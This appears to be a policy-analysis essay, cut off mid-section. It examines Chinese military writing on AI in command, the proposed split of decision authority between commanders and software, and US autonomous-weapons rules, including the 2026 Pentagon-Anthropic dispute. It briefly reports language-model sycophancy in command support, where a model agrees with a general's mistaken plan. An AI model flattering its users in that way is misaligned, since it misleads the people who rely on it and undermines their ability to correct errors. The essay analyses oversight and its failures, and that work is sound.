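The "battlefield singularity" is a predicted point at which combat moves too fast for human judgement. Kania introduced the idea to many English-speaking readers in *数字化*, a June 2017 essay for the American online journal The Strategy Bridge, and in a longer report that November, which used the phrase as its title. In both she attributed it to "certain PLA thinkers", but her notes point to only one, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. His article, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" in Kania's translation, appeared on China Military Online, a PLA news site, on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. Someone may have used the phrase in Chinese before him, but his article is the earliest source behind her accounts.

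In Kania's summary, Chen expected AI to speed up decisions and operations until the human mind could no longer keep pace. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping the ultimate authority to decide but not taking part in each combat decision. Intelligent machines would do most of the fighting, while people remained planners, administrators and commanders.

Chen's prediction is less drastic than its name suggests, because it still lets commanders overrule the machines. Kania went further and tentatively inferred that the PLA might be less averse than the United States to taking people out of the loop. But she doubted that the PLA had a consensus on the question and thought it unlikely to adopt full autonomy soon, partly because its leaders prefer to centralise control.

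How Chen's commanders could use their authority is less clear. In a hypothetical case where software revises its plan of attack every two seconds and an officer needs 30 seconds to understand a plan, the software will have made 15 revisions by the time the officer approves one. The officer can insist on the outdated plan, slow the software to one revision every 30 seconds, or approve a range of actions in advance and watch the results. The last option is closest to what Chen describes, but if the officer can't follow the plans, they can mainly just set limits beforehand and stop the whole operation when something has visibly gone wrong.

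Faster decisions also help less when forces take a long time to carry them out, a limit usually missing from the singularity argument. A fleet that needs six hours to reach its position gains little from a new plan every two seconds. Decision speed matters most where a decision can take effect almost at once, as in missile defence or the defence of computer networks. So if people do become too slow, this should happen at different times for different decisions. Several PLA authors have divided the work between people and software along roughly these lines.

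Engineers had been working on supervision before Chen wrote about it. Kania cites a 2010 article on drone control from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a 2016 patent for a system that lets one person control several drones. She mentions both as signs that Chinese authors were adopting the distinction between people in the loop and on the loop. Speed isn't always the reason for moving people into a supervisory role, since one operator can't steer a dozen aircraft by hand even in a slow operation.

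### Which decisions go to software

PLA authors describe the division of sensing, planning and deciding between officers and software as human-machine collaboration. Li Minghai of the National Defense University, as reported by Iida, gives the usual reasoning that machines should process the data because they are fast, precise and tireless. In his view, people should make the high-level decisions that require a degree of artistry, since they are creative, flexible and able to take the initiative. Xu Chunlei and colleagues imagine a closer union, in which future command systems will extend the commander's brain and form a joint "command brain", rather than remain tools outside it as they are today.

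Suppose a commander wants to destroy an air-defence site. Software combines drone video with radar data, marks the launchers, simulates a dozen plans and recommends three. The commander picks one. During the attack, the software reassigns targets whenever the enemy shoots down a drone. The commander made the central decision, but the software selected the evidence, the options and many of the details. Whether the commander controlled the use of force depends on how much of that work a person could have checked or stopped.

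In an April 2019 PLA Daily article, Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the PLA's Academy of Military Science made the clearest proposal for sharing authority. They distinguish the strategic level (the war as a whole), the campaign level (large operations) and the tactical level (individual fights). The table is based on Iida's account of their article.

| Level | Examples of decisions | Role of AI | Role of people |
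|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | When to start and end combat; control of weapons that can cause mass casualties | Assists | Keep the final decision, however good AI becomes |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets, allocating resources | Receives part of the authority | Keep the rest |
| Tactical | Selecting targets and giving permission to attack | Central; holds command authority in air, missile and network defence | Take direct command in politically sensitive, special or complex cases |

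Yuan and colleagues justify the tactical row by speed. AI reacts far faster than people, and they want to avoid failures caused by slow human reactions. Permission to attack is the step that keeps a person in the loop, and their proposal would remove people from it in many tactical fights. Their examples are defensive, and other armed forces also automate air and missile defence heavily. But the general category includes selecting targets for an attack, which need not be defensive.

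The plan gives people control only over the start of the war and the most destructive weapons, where there is usually the most time to decide. This makes sense if speed is the only concern, but distinction and proportionality require judgements about particular attacks, which people wouldn't make under this plan.

The exceptions help if someone recognises a sensitive case in time. Commanders who expect a missile attack might authorise an air-defence battery to fire automatically, and the battery might then detect a foreign patrol aircraft. An officer should take over because the case is politically sensitive, but must first notice and identify the aircraft before the software fires. A tactical mistake could then start a war, even though people were supposed to decide when it began.

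Other authors expect tactical autonomy to spread beyond defence. Li Fenglei, of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, predicts "machine-led warfare" in which people withdraw to the rear, set the strategy and command campaigns while machines fight at the front. Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming, who also helped write the 2019 proposal, expect future unmanned systems to search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces puts more emphasis on people. He argues that machines cannot surpass human creativity and that people will keep the core position in the decision cycle. His view is compatible with a good deal of automation, since people can direct a campaign without approving each shot.

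Not all authors draw the same conclusion from speed, either. Dong Jianmin, writing in China National Defense Daily in 2019, argued that a commander working alone would decide too late because people can't absorb so much changing information. He wanted software that would prompt commanders with fresh analysis. Li Minghai wrote that neural networks might eventually make decisions, including strategic ones, without any human involvement. He based that forecast on AI becoming much more capable as well as on people being slow.

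### The majority and the minority

Quotations can support almost any account of what "the PLA" thinks, so it matters how common each view is. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) looked for patterns in 52 articles by Chinese writers. They did the study for CNA, an American research organisation that works closely with the US Navy, and described it as preliminary. Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command at the strategic level but have only limited control at the tactical level. A minority expected machines to replace people because people would be too slow.

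The majority view is closer to the 2019 proposal, in which people keep the largest decisions and give up many of the small ones, than to a promise that a person will approve every attack. The two camps therefore differ little on tactical fights. They disagree more about whether the need for speed will eventually push people out of higher-level decisions as well.

Iida came to a similar conclusion from around 30 Chinese texts, more than half of them PLA Daily articles and most of them from 2018 to early 2020. He found that most writers expected people and AI to complement each other, and that the belief in a human final say at high levels remained firmly entrenched. He found no consensus on how to divide the roles, or even on a term for joint decision-making, for which he lists three. His article appeared in Japanese in 2020 and in English, with some updates, in January 2022.

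The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but it would be more so if they had used different kinds of evidence. Both relied on public writing about the same subject, and they may have included some of the same articles. People who write about intelligentized warfare are also probably more enthusiastic about it than the average officer. A majority of 52 articles is useful evidence about the public debate, but it doesn't show what percentage of PLA commanders hold the same view.

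### Doubts about data, testing, networks and trust

An author may want software to make tactical decisions but doubt that today's software is ready. Bresnick studied these doubts for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 were by authors who worked at ministries or other companies, or who gave no affiliation.

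Those 59 articles make up about 45% of the total, so discussion of obstacles was common. But Bresnick selected them because they discussed obstacles, so we can't infer from them that most Chinese experts were pessimistic. He also treated recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. This is a sensible way to read cautious authors, though someone may recommend better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad.

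The experts worried first about data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data of its own, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data is on paper and seldom available in digital form. Even data from a real battle may mislead software if the enemy used decoys and nobody can say afterwards what a sensor detected.

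Several authors doubted that people could trust the results. They wrote that AI could not explain its recommendations well, make value judgements or tell combatants from civilians. Others noted that sensors have difficulty distinguishing military from civilian ships in crowded waters, which would matter a great deal in a war near the Chinese coast. They also worried about automation bias and software that might start or escalate a war by mistake. Testing could expose some of these faults beforehand, but the experts considered the PLA's standards and testing practices too weak.

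Unlike the other doubts, those about networks can be a reason for more autonomy. The experts feared that an enemy might jam communications, corrupt training data or take over a system without being noticed. They also doubted that military links could carry enough drone video quickly enough. A force that expects to lose most of its links in a war has a reason to let its drones continue operating on their own, even if it doesn't fully trust them.

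Most of these objections concern the state of the technology, and none of them commits the PLA to keeping a person in the decision once the technology improves. The writers Bresnick studied generally favoured developing the weapons despite the risks. His sample ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, so it contains little of the later debate about large language models. The complaint that AI can handle only narrow tasks has become less convincing since then. The PLA's lack of combat data remains, because better models do not supply records of battles it has never fought.

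### Language models and agents in command, 2025 and 2026

On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily published an article arguing that AI should support commanders, not replace them, partly because it lacks self-awareness (The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025)). The Indian newspaper DT Next quotes the article's preferred model as "humans plan and AI executes". Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, but commanders would make the final decisions because nobody can fully see how AI reaches its conclusions.

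This formula still leaves unclear whether the "final decision" means approving the operation or approving every strike. Under the first meaning, if a commander plans an attack on an armoured brigade and AI executes it, the AI may still choose which vehicles to hit. An author who supported the 2019 division of authority could accept that meaning without changing their position.

Three weeks later the same newspaper printed a more speculative essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). It discussed how artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, would affect war. Hu Xiaofeng is a senior figure in Chinese war-gaming and had been writing about AI in command since at least 2016. PLA Daily was thus willing to publish authors who looked well beyond current systems while telling readers that machines could not replace commanders.

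Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the newspaper has for years repeated the reassurance that machines may sort sensor data, draft options and shorten the time before action, but authority and responsibility stay with the commander. He considers this a promise that the PLA "may no longer be able to keep". The worry is plausible even if the promise is never withdrawn, because commanders can stay responsible for results they influence less and less.

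Two technical papers from 2026 cover AI for decision support. In *作战方案智能推荐方法综述*, Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the National University of Defense Technology review ways for AI to recommend operational plans. *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* (2026), in the same journal issue, describes a language model specialised in command and control that works alongside other models to help commanders make decisions when their data is scattered. Such software could make planning much faster without giving any weapon more autonomy to fire.

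Other researchers are using AI agents, programs that pursue goals and take several steps on their own. *基于大模型技术的可视化作战实验系统构建* (2026) combines language models, image models and multiple agents to simulate combat. An undated report, Casawi's *WORLD’S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, describes a program that stands in for senior PLA commanders in large simulations because they are too few and have too little time. The program can command without human interference, but only inside the laboratory, where its orders are simulated. It would matter more for human control if officers trained against such a program and then began to rely on its judgement in real operations.

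The war between the United States, Israel and Iran gave advocates of faster AI adoption a new argument by making the enemy's speed less hypothetical for PLA planners. In April, Liu (2026) reported on a PLA Daily commentary that called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI more quickly. The commentator thought the war was the first in which a force had used AI throughout the cycle of operations.

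Yet on 9 June the newspaper warned about a weakness of language models that earlier writers had hardly discussed. Models often learn from human approval, which can teach them to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The author called such sycophancy a "severe threat" to command, the South China Morning Post reported. Suppose a general favours a landing at one beach and asks the model to compare it with two others. A sycophantic model finds reasons for the first beach, and the general becomes more confident without having learned anything. Human-machine collaboration is meant to let each side correct the other's errors, but keeping the general in the loop does not achieve this when the software repeats the general's errors.

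In August 2026, the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026) described two articles in the latest issue of China Military Science, the country's leading defence journal. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decision-making in real time. Scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology made a milder proposal, to use AI to improve joint human-machine decisions and help commanders process information and draw up plans.

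Zhu's rank makes his article important, and "automate" is a stronger word than "assist". But his position may not be very new. Yuan and colleagues had proposed in 2019 that AI take command in fast tactical fights, and the real-time decisions Zhu refers to may well be of the same kind. Syzov's report doesn't make clear whether Zhu meant that AI should also decide at the campaign level, which would go further than the 2019 proposal.

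PLA Daily published both encouraging and cautious articles on military AI in autumn 2026. On 1 October, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", 2026) argued that technical superiority does not turn into fighting power by itself. It said that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons had not changed war through technology alone. Three weeks later, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), on the timing and momentum of intelligentization, opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical progress changes the way armies fight, often against their commanders' will. On 3 November, *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) said that AI strengthens every step of an operation and that studying how it does so is a key to gaining the advantage.

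On this evidence, commanders are still meant to have the final say. The discussion has shifted from whether AI can help in command to how fast the PLA should adopt it and what new errors it may cause. Half a dozen articles are too few to show whether the minority that expects machines to replace people has grown since the CNA study. I would put more weight on the growing range of tasks that writers assign to software, because it leaves less for humans to decide, even when the writer wants a human to make the final decision.

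### How far the articles can be read as policy

PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, so its articles carry more weight than an independent magazine's would. Its editors are unlikely to print views that the leadership considers unacceptable, but the leadership has not necessarily adopted the views they print. The newspaper has published both Yuan and colleagues' plan to give AI tactical authority and repeated assurances that commanders decide, and it has never had to reconcile the two in a rule that a missile crew could follow.

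The journals are further from policy. Contributors try to persuade colleagues, attract research money and build careers, and a headquarters may never use the planning model an engineer proposes. Bresnick warns that even PLA-affiliated contributors may not know about the latest systems or have permission to discuss them. He still thinks they are unlikely to mislead readers on purpose, since they write in Chinese mainly for other Chinese specialists. Censorship and self-censorship are a bigger problem for his method, because they can remove doubts from the published record and make agreement look wider than it is.

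Xi's speeches, the white papers and the five-year plans have much more authority, but they deal with modernisation in general terms. The PLA's doctrine on delegation would settle the matter, because it covers who may let software select a target, under what conditions, and who can stop it. That doctrine is not public, so we can't establish from Chen's article that the PLA plans to let combat move too fast for its commanders, or from the newspaper's assurances that an officer will approve each attack. The 2019 proposal is more informative than either because it names the decisions to hand over, but it remains the opinion of three researchers.

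## The argument that weaker outside checks mean less human control, 2017 to 2026

Outsiders who cannot read the PLA's rules on delegation often reason from China's political system instead. They argue that leaders who face no opposition party, free press or independent court lose less when a machine kills the wrong people, and so will give up human control sooner. The argument depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

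### Who has made the argument

Two years before Kania raised the possibility that the PLA might accept full autonomy more readily, Robert Work, then the second-ranking official in the US Department of Defense, went further. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, hypothesized that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weak link and do not trust them. His evidence was the Soviet "reconnaissance strike complex", a scheme for linking sensors to long-range precision weapons, which he said the Soviets had conceived as completely automated.

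Work had much less evidence about China, and said only that it was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (2015) added an armed ground robot that the Harbin Institute of Technology had shown at a conference in Beijing, but seeing a robot on display isn't enough to tell who would decide when it fires. The report's Russian example was more relevant because it addressed human control directly. In March 2014, Russia's Strategic Missile Forces announced that they would guard five missile sites with armed sentry robots able to select and destroy targets with no person in or on the loop.

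In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Work served as vice chair, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty. Work later became more cautious. In September 2022 he told reporters, "We don't know how authoritarian countries will view this," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. He added that they might give machines more authority than the West would be comfortable with.

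Brookings' *"AI weapons" in China's military innovation* makes the narrower claim that the PLA could rush out unsafe or untested weapons in its search for an advantage. It also found that Chinese military researchers were starting to debate safety, law and ethics, but it could not determine with confidence whether the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, raises the stronger worry that adversaries will let machines run the whole decision cycle while American forces wait for a person to decide, but it doesn't name a country that has done so.

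Work originally argued that authoritarian leaders would automate because they distrust their own soldiers, a problem of control inside the army. He did not mention courts, voters or newspapers. Under the argument from outside checks, a leader could trust every officer and still automate because nobody would punish him for the machine's mistakes. Evidence that leaders distrust their soldiers therefore does not support that argument.

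Soviet practice was also more mixed than Work's example suggests. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours about the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system signaled five incoming American missiles. He distrusted the system and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. The case shows a one-party state keeping a person at the point where a mistake would have been most dangerous for its leaders, but it doesn't refute Work, because nuclear warning is a different job from aiming conventional missiles.

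### The argument as an inequality

The reasoning has four steps. Speed wins engagements, and the human step costs time. In a democracy, courts, legislatures, the press, voters and company staff make leaders pay for wrongful strikes. Where those checks are weak, leaders pay less and so delegate more. A simple inequality shows how the steps fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Leaders keep the human step if

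*a × e × H > q × L*

- *e* is the added chance of a wrongful strike without a person.
- *H* is the harm such a strike does.
- *a* is the share of that harm for which leaders have to answer.
- *q* is the added chance of losing because of the delay.
- *L* is the size of that loss.

Suppose the harm, *e × H*, is 4 and the cost of delay, *q × L*, is 2. Leaders who answer for all the harm (*a* = 1) compare 4 with 2 and keep the person. Leaders who answer for 30% of it (*a* = 0.3) compare 1.2 with 2 and delegate. The table keeps *e × H* at 4 and changes the cost of delay.

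| Cost of delay (*q × L*) | Leaders with *a* = 1 | Leaders with *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the person | Keep the person |
| 2 | Keep the person | Delegate |
| 5 | Delegate | Delegate |

The two governments choose differently only when the loss from delay is between 1.2 and 4. Neither has a reason to delegate below that range, and both do above it. Missile defence is probably above the range for most governments, since American ships and Israeli batteries already fire automatically. In the speech where he warned of authoritarian automation, Work said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but that the United States wanted machines to protect it from attacks at machine speed. An attack planned over several days is probably below the range. The political system should matter most for decisions that people could make in time but only at some military disadvantage,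 such as whether to strike a mobile missile launcher before it moves.

The inequality also assumes that leaders answer fully for a defeat, whatever their political system. If they answer for only a share of the loss, *b*, the right-hand side becomes *b × q × L*. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, leaders compare 1.2 with 1 and keep the person after all. The choice therefore depends on how much leaders answer for wrongful strikes relative to defeats, and outside checks affect both. Voters who punish a government for killing foreign civilians may punish it harder for losing a battle or for the deaths of its own soldiers. In an April 2026 report, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says that one benefit of autonomy is having fewer soldiers in harm's way. Democratic accountability could therefore push leaders towards automation.

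A single value of *a* also hides differences between kinds of harm. A dictator may face few consequences for a strike on foreign civilians, but he can't escape them if a machine sinks one of his own ships or starts a war with a nuclear power. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of expected harm come from such accidents and 1 from civilian deaths. Leaders who answer fully for the first and for 30% of the second bear 3.3 units of that harm, which is still above 2, so they keep the person. On this reasoning, weak outside checks should do most damage where the likely victims are civilians with no powerful state backing them.

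### Whether the human step costs time and prevents errors

The Cipher Brief essay gives good evidence that speed matters, but the evidence comes from computer networks. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Defenders who wait for a person to approve each repair are at a clear disadvantage against attackers that fast. The author chose cyber as the easier case because it puts fewer lives directly at risk, and the essay gives no similar figures for lethal force.

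How many errors a person prevents depends on the setting. Ray Ramos commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he nevertheless argues against letting machines make such decisions in ground combat. He thinks software that compared the sensor data might have warned him, but he doubts that it could judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

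One firefight can't establish how often people or machines make mistakes, so Ramos's distinction between settings is more useful than the anecdote. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. There, *e* could be close to zero, or negative if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a tired crew. But even in such settings, automated defences have killed friendly forces. Scharre gives the example of American Patriot missile batteries, which did so in 2003.

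The human step prevents errors only if the person has the time and information to catch them. The Cipher Brief essay cites reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators, under heavy pressure to keep up the pace of strikes, approved targets from a system called Lavender without being able to verify them properly. The essay argues that such approval is the worst of both options because it delays the attack without making it safer. In the inequality, *e* falls to almost zero while *q* stays the same.

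Leaders may still want a nominal reviewer, because an operator who signs off on a strike can take the blame for it. That lowers *a*, the share the leaders answer for, without any change in the political system. Israel has contested elections and newspapers that exposed the practice, so its case also shows that a democracy can formally keep human approval while losing much of its substance. Outside checks reward what outsiders can see, and outsiders can see whether an official policy mentions a human much more easily than they can learn how many seconds that human had to review a strike.

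### The outside checks in each country

China has a stricter legal duty than the United States in only one area, formal weapons reviews. It is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires these reviews. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Neither government routinely publishes the results, and even a published review by a government's own lawyers would be a weak outside check. Most of the other differences favour the United States.

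| Check | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on autonomous weapons | A public directive | No published PLA equivalent known |
| Legislature | Can question officials, change the law and withhold money | Works under Party leadership and does not openly oppose military programmes |
| Courts | Companies can sue the government | Courts answer to the Party |
| Press and campaigners | Can publish leaks and criticism | Censorship restricts both |
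| Companies | Can refuse contract terms, at a price | Party committees inside firms and a 2017 law on assisting state intelligence work leave little room for open refusal |

These differences are large, and they support the claim that Chinese leaders are held accountable for less. But the argument also depends on the American checks working when a government wants to move fast.

The US Department of Defense's public directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that select and engage targets by themselves generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised defensive systems.

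The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense (2023)). The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgement here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. Scharre likewise says that keeping people in the loop is not official policy, although American officers often talk about it. A commander who activates a weapon for a given area and purpose could therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

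Outsiders have little way to check how the Pentagon applies these rules. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the Pentagon had waived it. The deputy secretary may largely waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". When reporters asked again in 2023 how the Pentagon was carrying out the new version, it gave no clear answer (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)). The public can read the American rule, unlike the PLA's, but can't tell whether it has ever stopped a weapon.

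The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, summarises a provision that requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. This would give some elected politicians information they could act on, but only after the waiver had been granted, and the Pentagon could put part of it in a classified annex.

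On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim of the update, quoted in a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

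A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the annual defence bill. Nothing comparable happens in public in China. But a letter and a committee vote don't bind the Pentagon, and Congress often pushes it to adopt AI faster. The defence act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to do this, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*.

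### The 2026 dispute over American AI models

A conflict between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic tested several of the American checks at once. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memoranda that, with a speech three days later, set out an "AI-first" agenda to be pursued at wartime speed (Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026)). He told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its contract's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

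On 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic sued in March and won at least a temporary victory. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that it was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards.

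Allowing "any lawful use" would leave a good deal of room for autonomous weapons once the company's limits were gone, because neither the law of armed conflict nor Directive 3000.09 explicitly requires a person to approve each attack. It would not order the military to remove people from attacks. The Pentagon could insist on the phrase simply because it did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations were acceptable, and elected governments have a reasonable claim to make that decision themselves.

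The dispute supports the regime-type argument in one respect. Anthropic, an American company, publicly refused its own country's defence ministry, took it to court and attracted press coverage around the world. A Chinese company would have no realistic way to do the same to the PLA. But Anthropic suffered most of the immediate consequences, whereas the argument depends on leaders suffering them. The June memorandum then made refusal riskier for other companies. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, and to stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. It also makes commanders personally accountable for its principles, which is a kind of check, but one inside the chain of command.

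The company's limits were also narrow. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in its war on Iran, as part of the Maven targeting system. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover such decision support. The group also cites a letter of 11 March in which senators asked Hegseth about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties in Iran. Such letters are a difference from China, but how much *a* differs between the two countries depends on whether anyone in power faces consequences because of them.

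### Evidence on regime type and delegation

None of these sources measures whether authoritarian governments delegate more. Neither Work nor the Cipher Brief essay cites a survey, experiment or comparison of countries, and Work relied on one historical case. The CNA study counted opinions within one country. It has no matching sample of American military writers, so it can't show that the attitudes it found are typical of a one-party state.

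A cross-country comparison would have to record which armed forces let weapons attack without human approval, then control for wealth, technology and the threats each country faces. But few countries can build advanced autonomous weapons, and those that can keep the important rules secret. Russia, Israel and the United States also differ from China in so many ways that comparing a handful of countries would not isolate the effect of the political system. Democracies also publish more of their policies, so a comparison based on published policies might make China appear to have fewer limits on delegation than it does relative to them.

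Researchers could test the mechanism more directly with an experiment. They could give officers a targeting scenario with little time to decide, tell a random half of them that any wrongful strike would become public, and ask whether a person or the software should approve the attack. If the threat of publicity made no difference among American officers, that would seriously weaken the argument, even without Chinese data. If it did make a difference, that would show that accountability can affect whether officers delegate the decision to software, but not that it outweighs fear of defeat in a real war. PLA officers would be much harder to recruit, and their answers would be harder to trust.

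### Fear of the other side's choice

In the inequality, the disadvantage of delay is fixed, but in practice it depends on what the enemy does. Scharre recalls that Work once asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. The Congressional Research Service notes that some senior American military and defence leaders have said the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The April 2026 PLA Daily commentary on the war with Iran used similar reasoning.

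This fear can be self-fulfilling. In the same invented example, suppose the loss from delay is 2 if the rival keeps people in its decisions and 5 if it delegates. Leaders with *a* = 1 and *e × H* = 4 would keep the person if they trusted the rival to do the same. If they think the rival will delegate with probability *p*, their expected loss from delay is 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4 when *p* is above two-thirds. Two democracies that each thought the other this likely to delegate would both do so, although both would have preferred not to.

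Political systems still matter in this version because they affect how much leaders must fear the rival before they delegate. Leaders with *a* = 0.6 would also keep the person if they trusted the rival, since 2.4 is more than 2. But they would delegate once they put the chance of the rival delegating above about 13%. If China's leaders are in this position, American talk of inevitable automation could be enough to make them delegate, which would confirm what the Americans had feared.

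In February 2022 General David Thompson, then second in command of the US Space Force, told cadets that the United States would need machines that decide to kill, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memorandum of 30 November set a target of initial operations by 1 October 2027. Under the memorandum, if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

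The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and many of those could have remote pilots who approve every attack. A planner in Beijing can't tell from the command's name or the drones themselves whether a person approves each attack, and American planners can't tell this about Chinese swarms either. Each side has reason to prepare for attacks without human approval, so secrecy about the human role is dangerous even when the secret rules are cautious.

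Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could obtain waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Such a law would take part of the choice away from leaders, whatever their value of *a*. But five seconds is only a third of the time the officer in the earlier missile example needed to check one object. The waivers would also limit how much the law could reassure China, since a government is most likely to use them in a crisis, when reassurance matters.

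Automation on both sides also increases the harm an error can do, which weakens the incentive to race. Scharre compares the danger to a "flash crash", when trading programs react to one another faster than people can intervene. No authority can halt a war between two automated forces the way a stock exchange can halt trading. In the illustration, if the rival's automation raised *e × H* from 4 to 6 and the loss from delay rose to 5, leaders with *a* = 1 would keep human control. Leaders with *a* = 0.6 would weigh the harm at only 3.6 and delegate, unless they recognised that much of the added harm was the risk of a war they had not chosen, for which they would be held fully accountable.

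## Party control of the army: a reason to automate or a reason not to

Chinese officers have little to fear from courts, voters or newspapers, but the Communist Party watches them closely from inside the army. Some analysts expect leaders who distrust their officers to prefer machines, while others expect a Party that demands absolute control to refuse to entrust the use of force to any system it cannot predict.

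### How the Party commands the PLA

Under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", only the Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA, as Chen notes in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. Since 2017 the Commission has had seven seats: Xi as chairman, two vice chairmen and four members. One of the four members runs the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. The "chairman responsibility system" gives Xi the final say. Lim thinks Xi may now regard the Commission as increasingly ceremonial, because operational authority passes through him and his personal staff.

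The Party is also present in every unit. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), an analysis from a US Army command, describes how this works in the ground forces. Each unit from the company upwards has a political officer, called a commissar in brigades and larger formations. The commander handles tactics and operations, the political officer handles loyalty, morale and discipline, and in theory they have equal authority. Major decisions go to the unit's Party committee, where the political officer is secretary and the commander is deputy secretary, and both must accept its vote. The staff draft a plan of attack, the committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval.

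The political officer also reports on the commander's loyalty through a separate chain. In *The PLA and Mission Command*, Larry Wortzel (2024), a retired US Army colonel, doubts that the two are equals. He writes that the political officer tends to dominate because he controls promotions, awards and the files on each soldier's political reliability.

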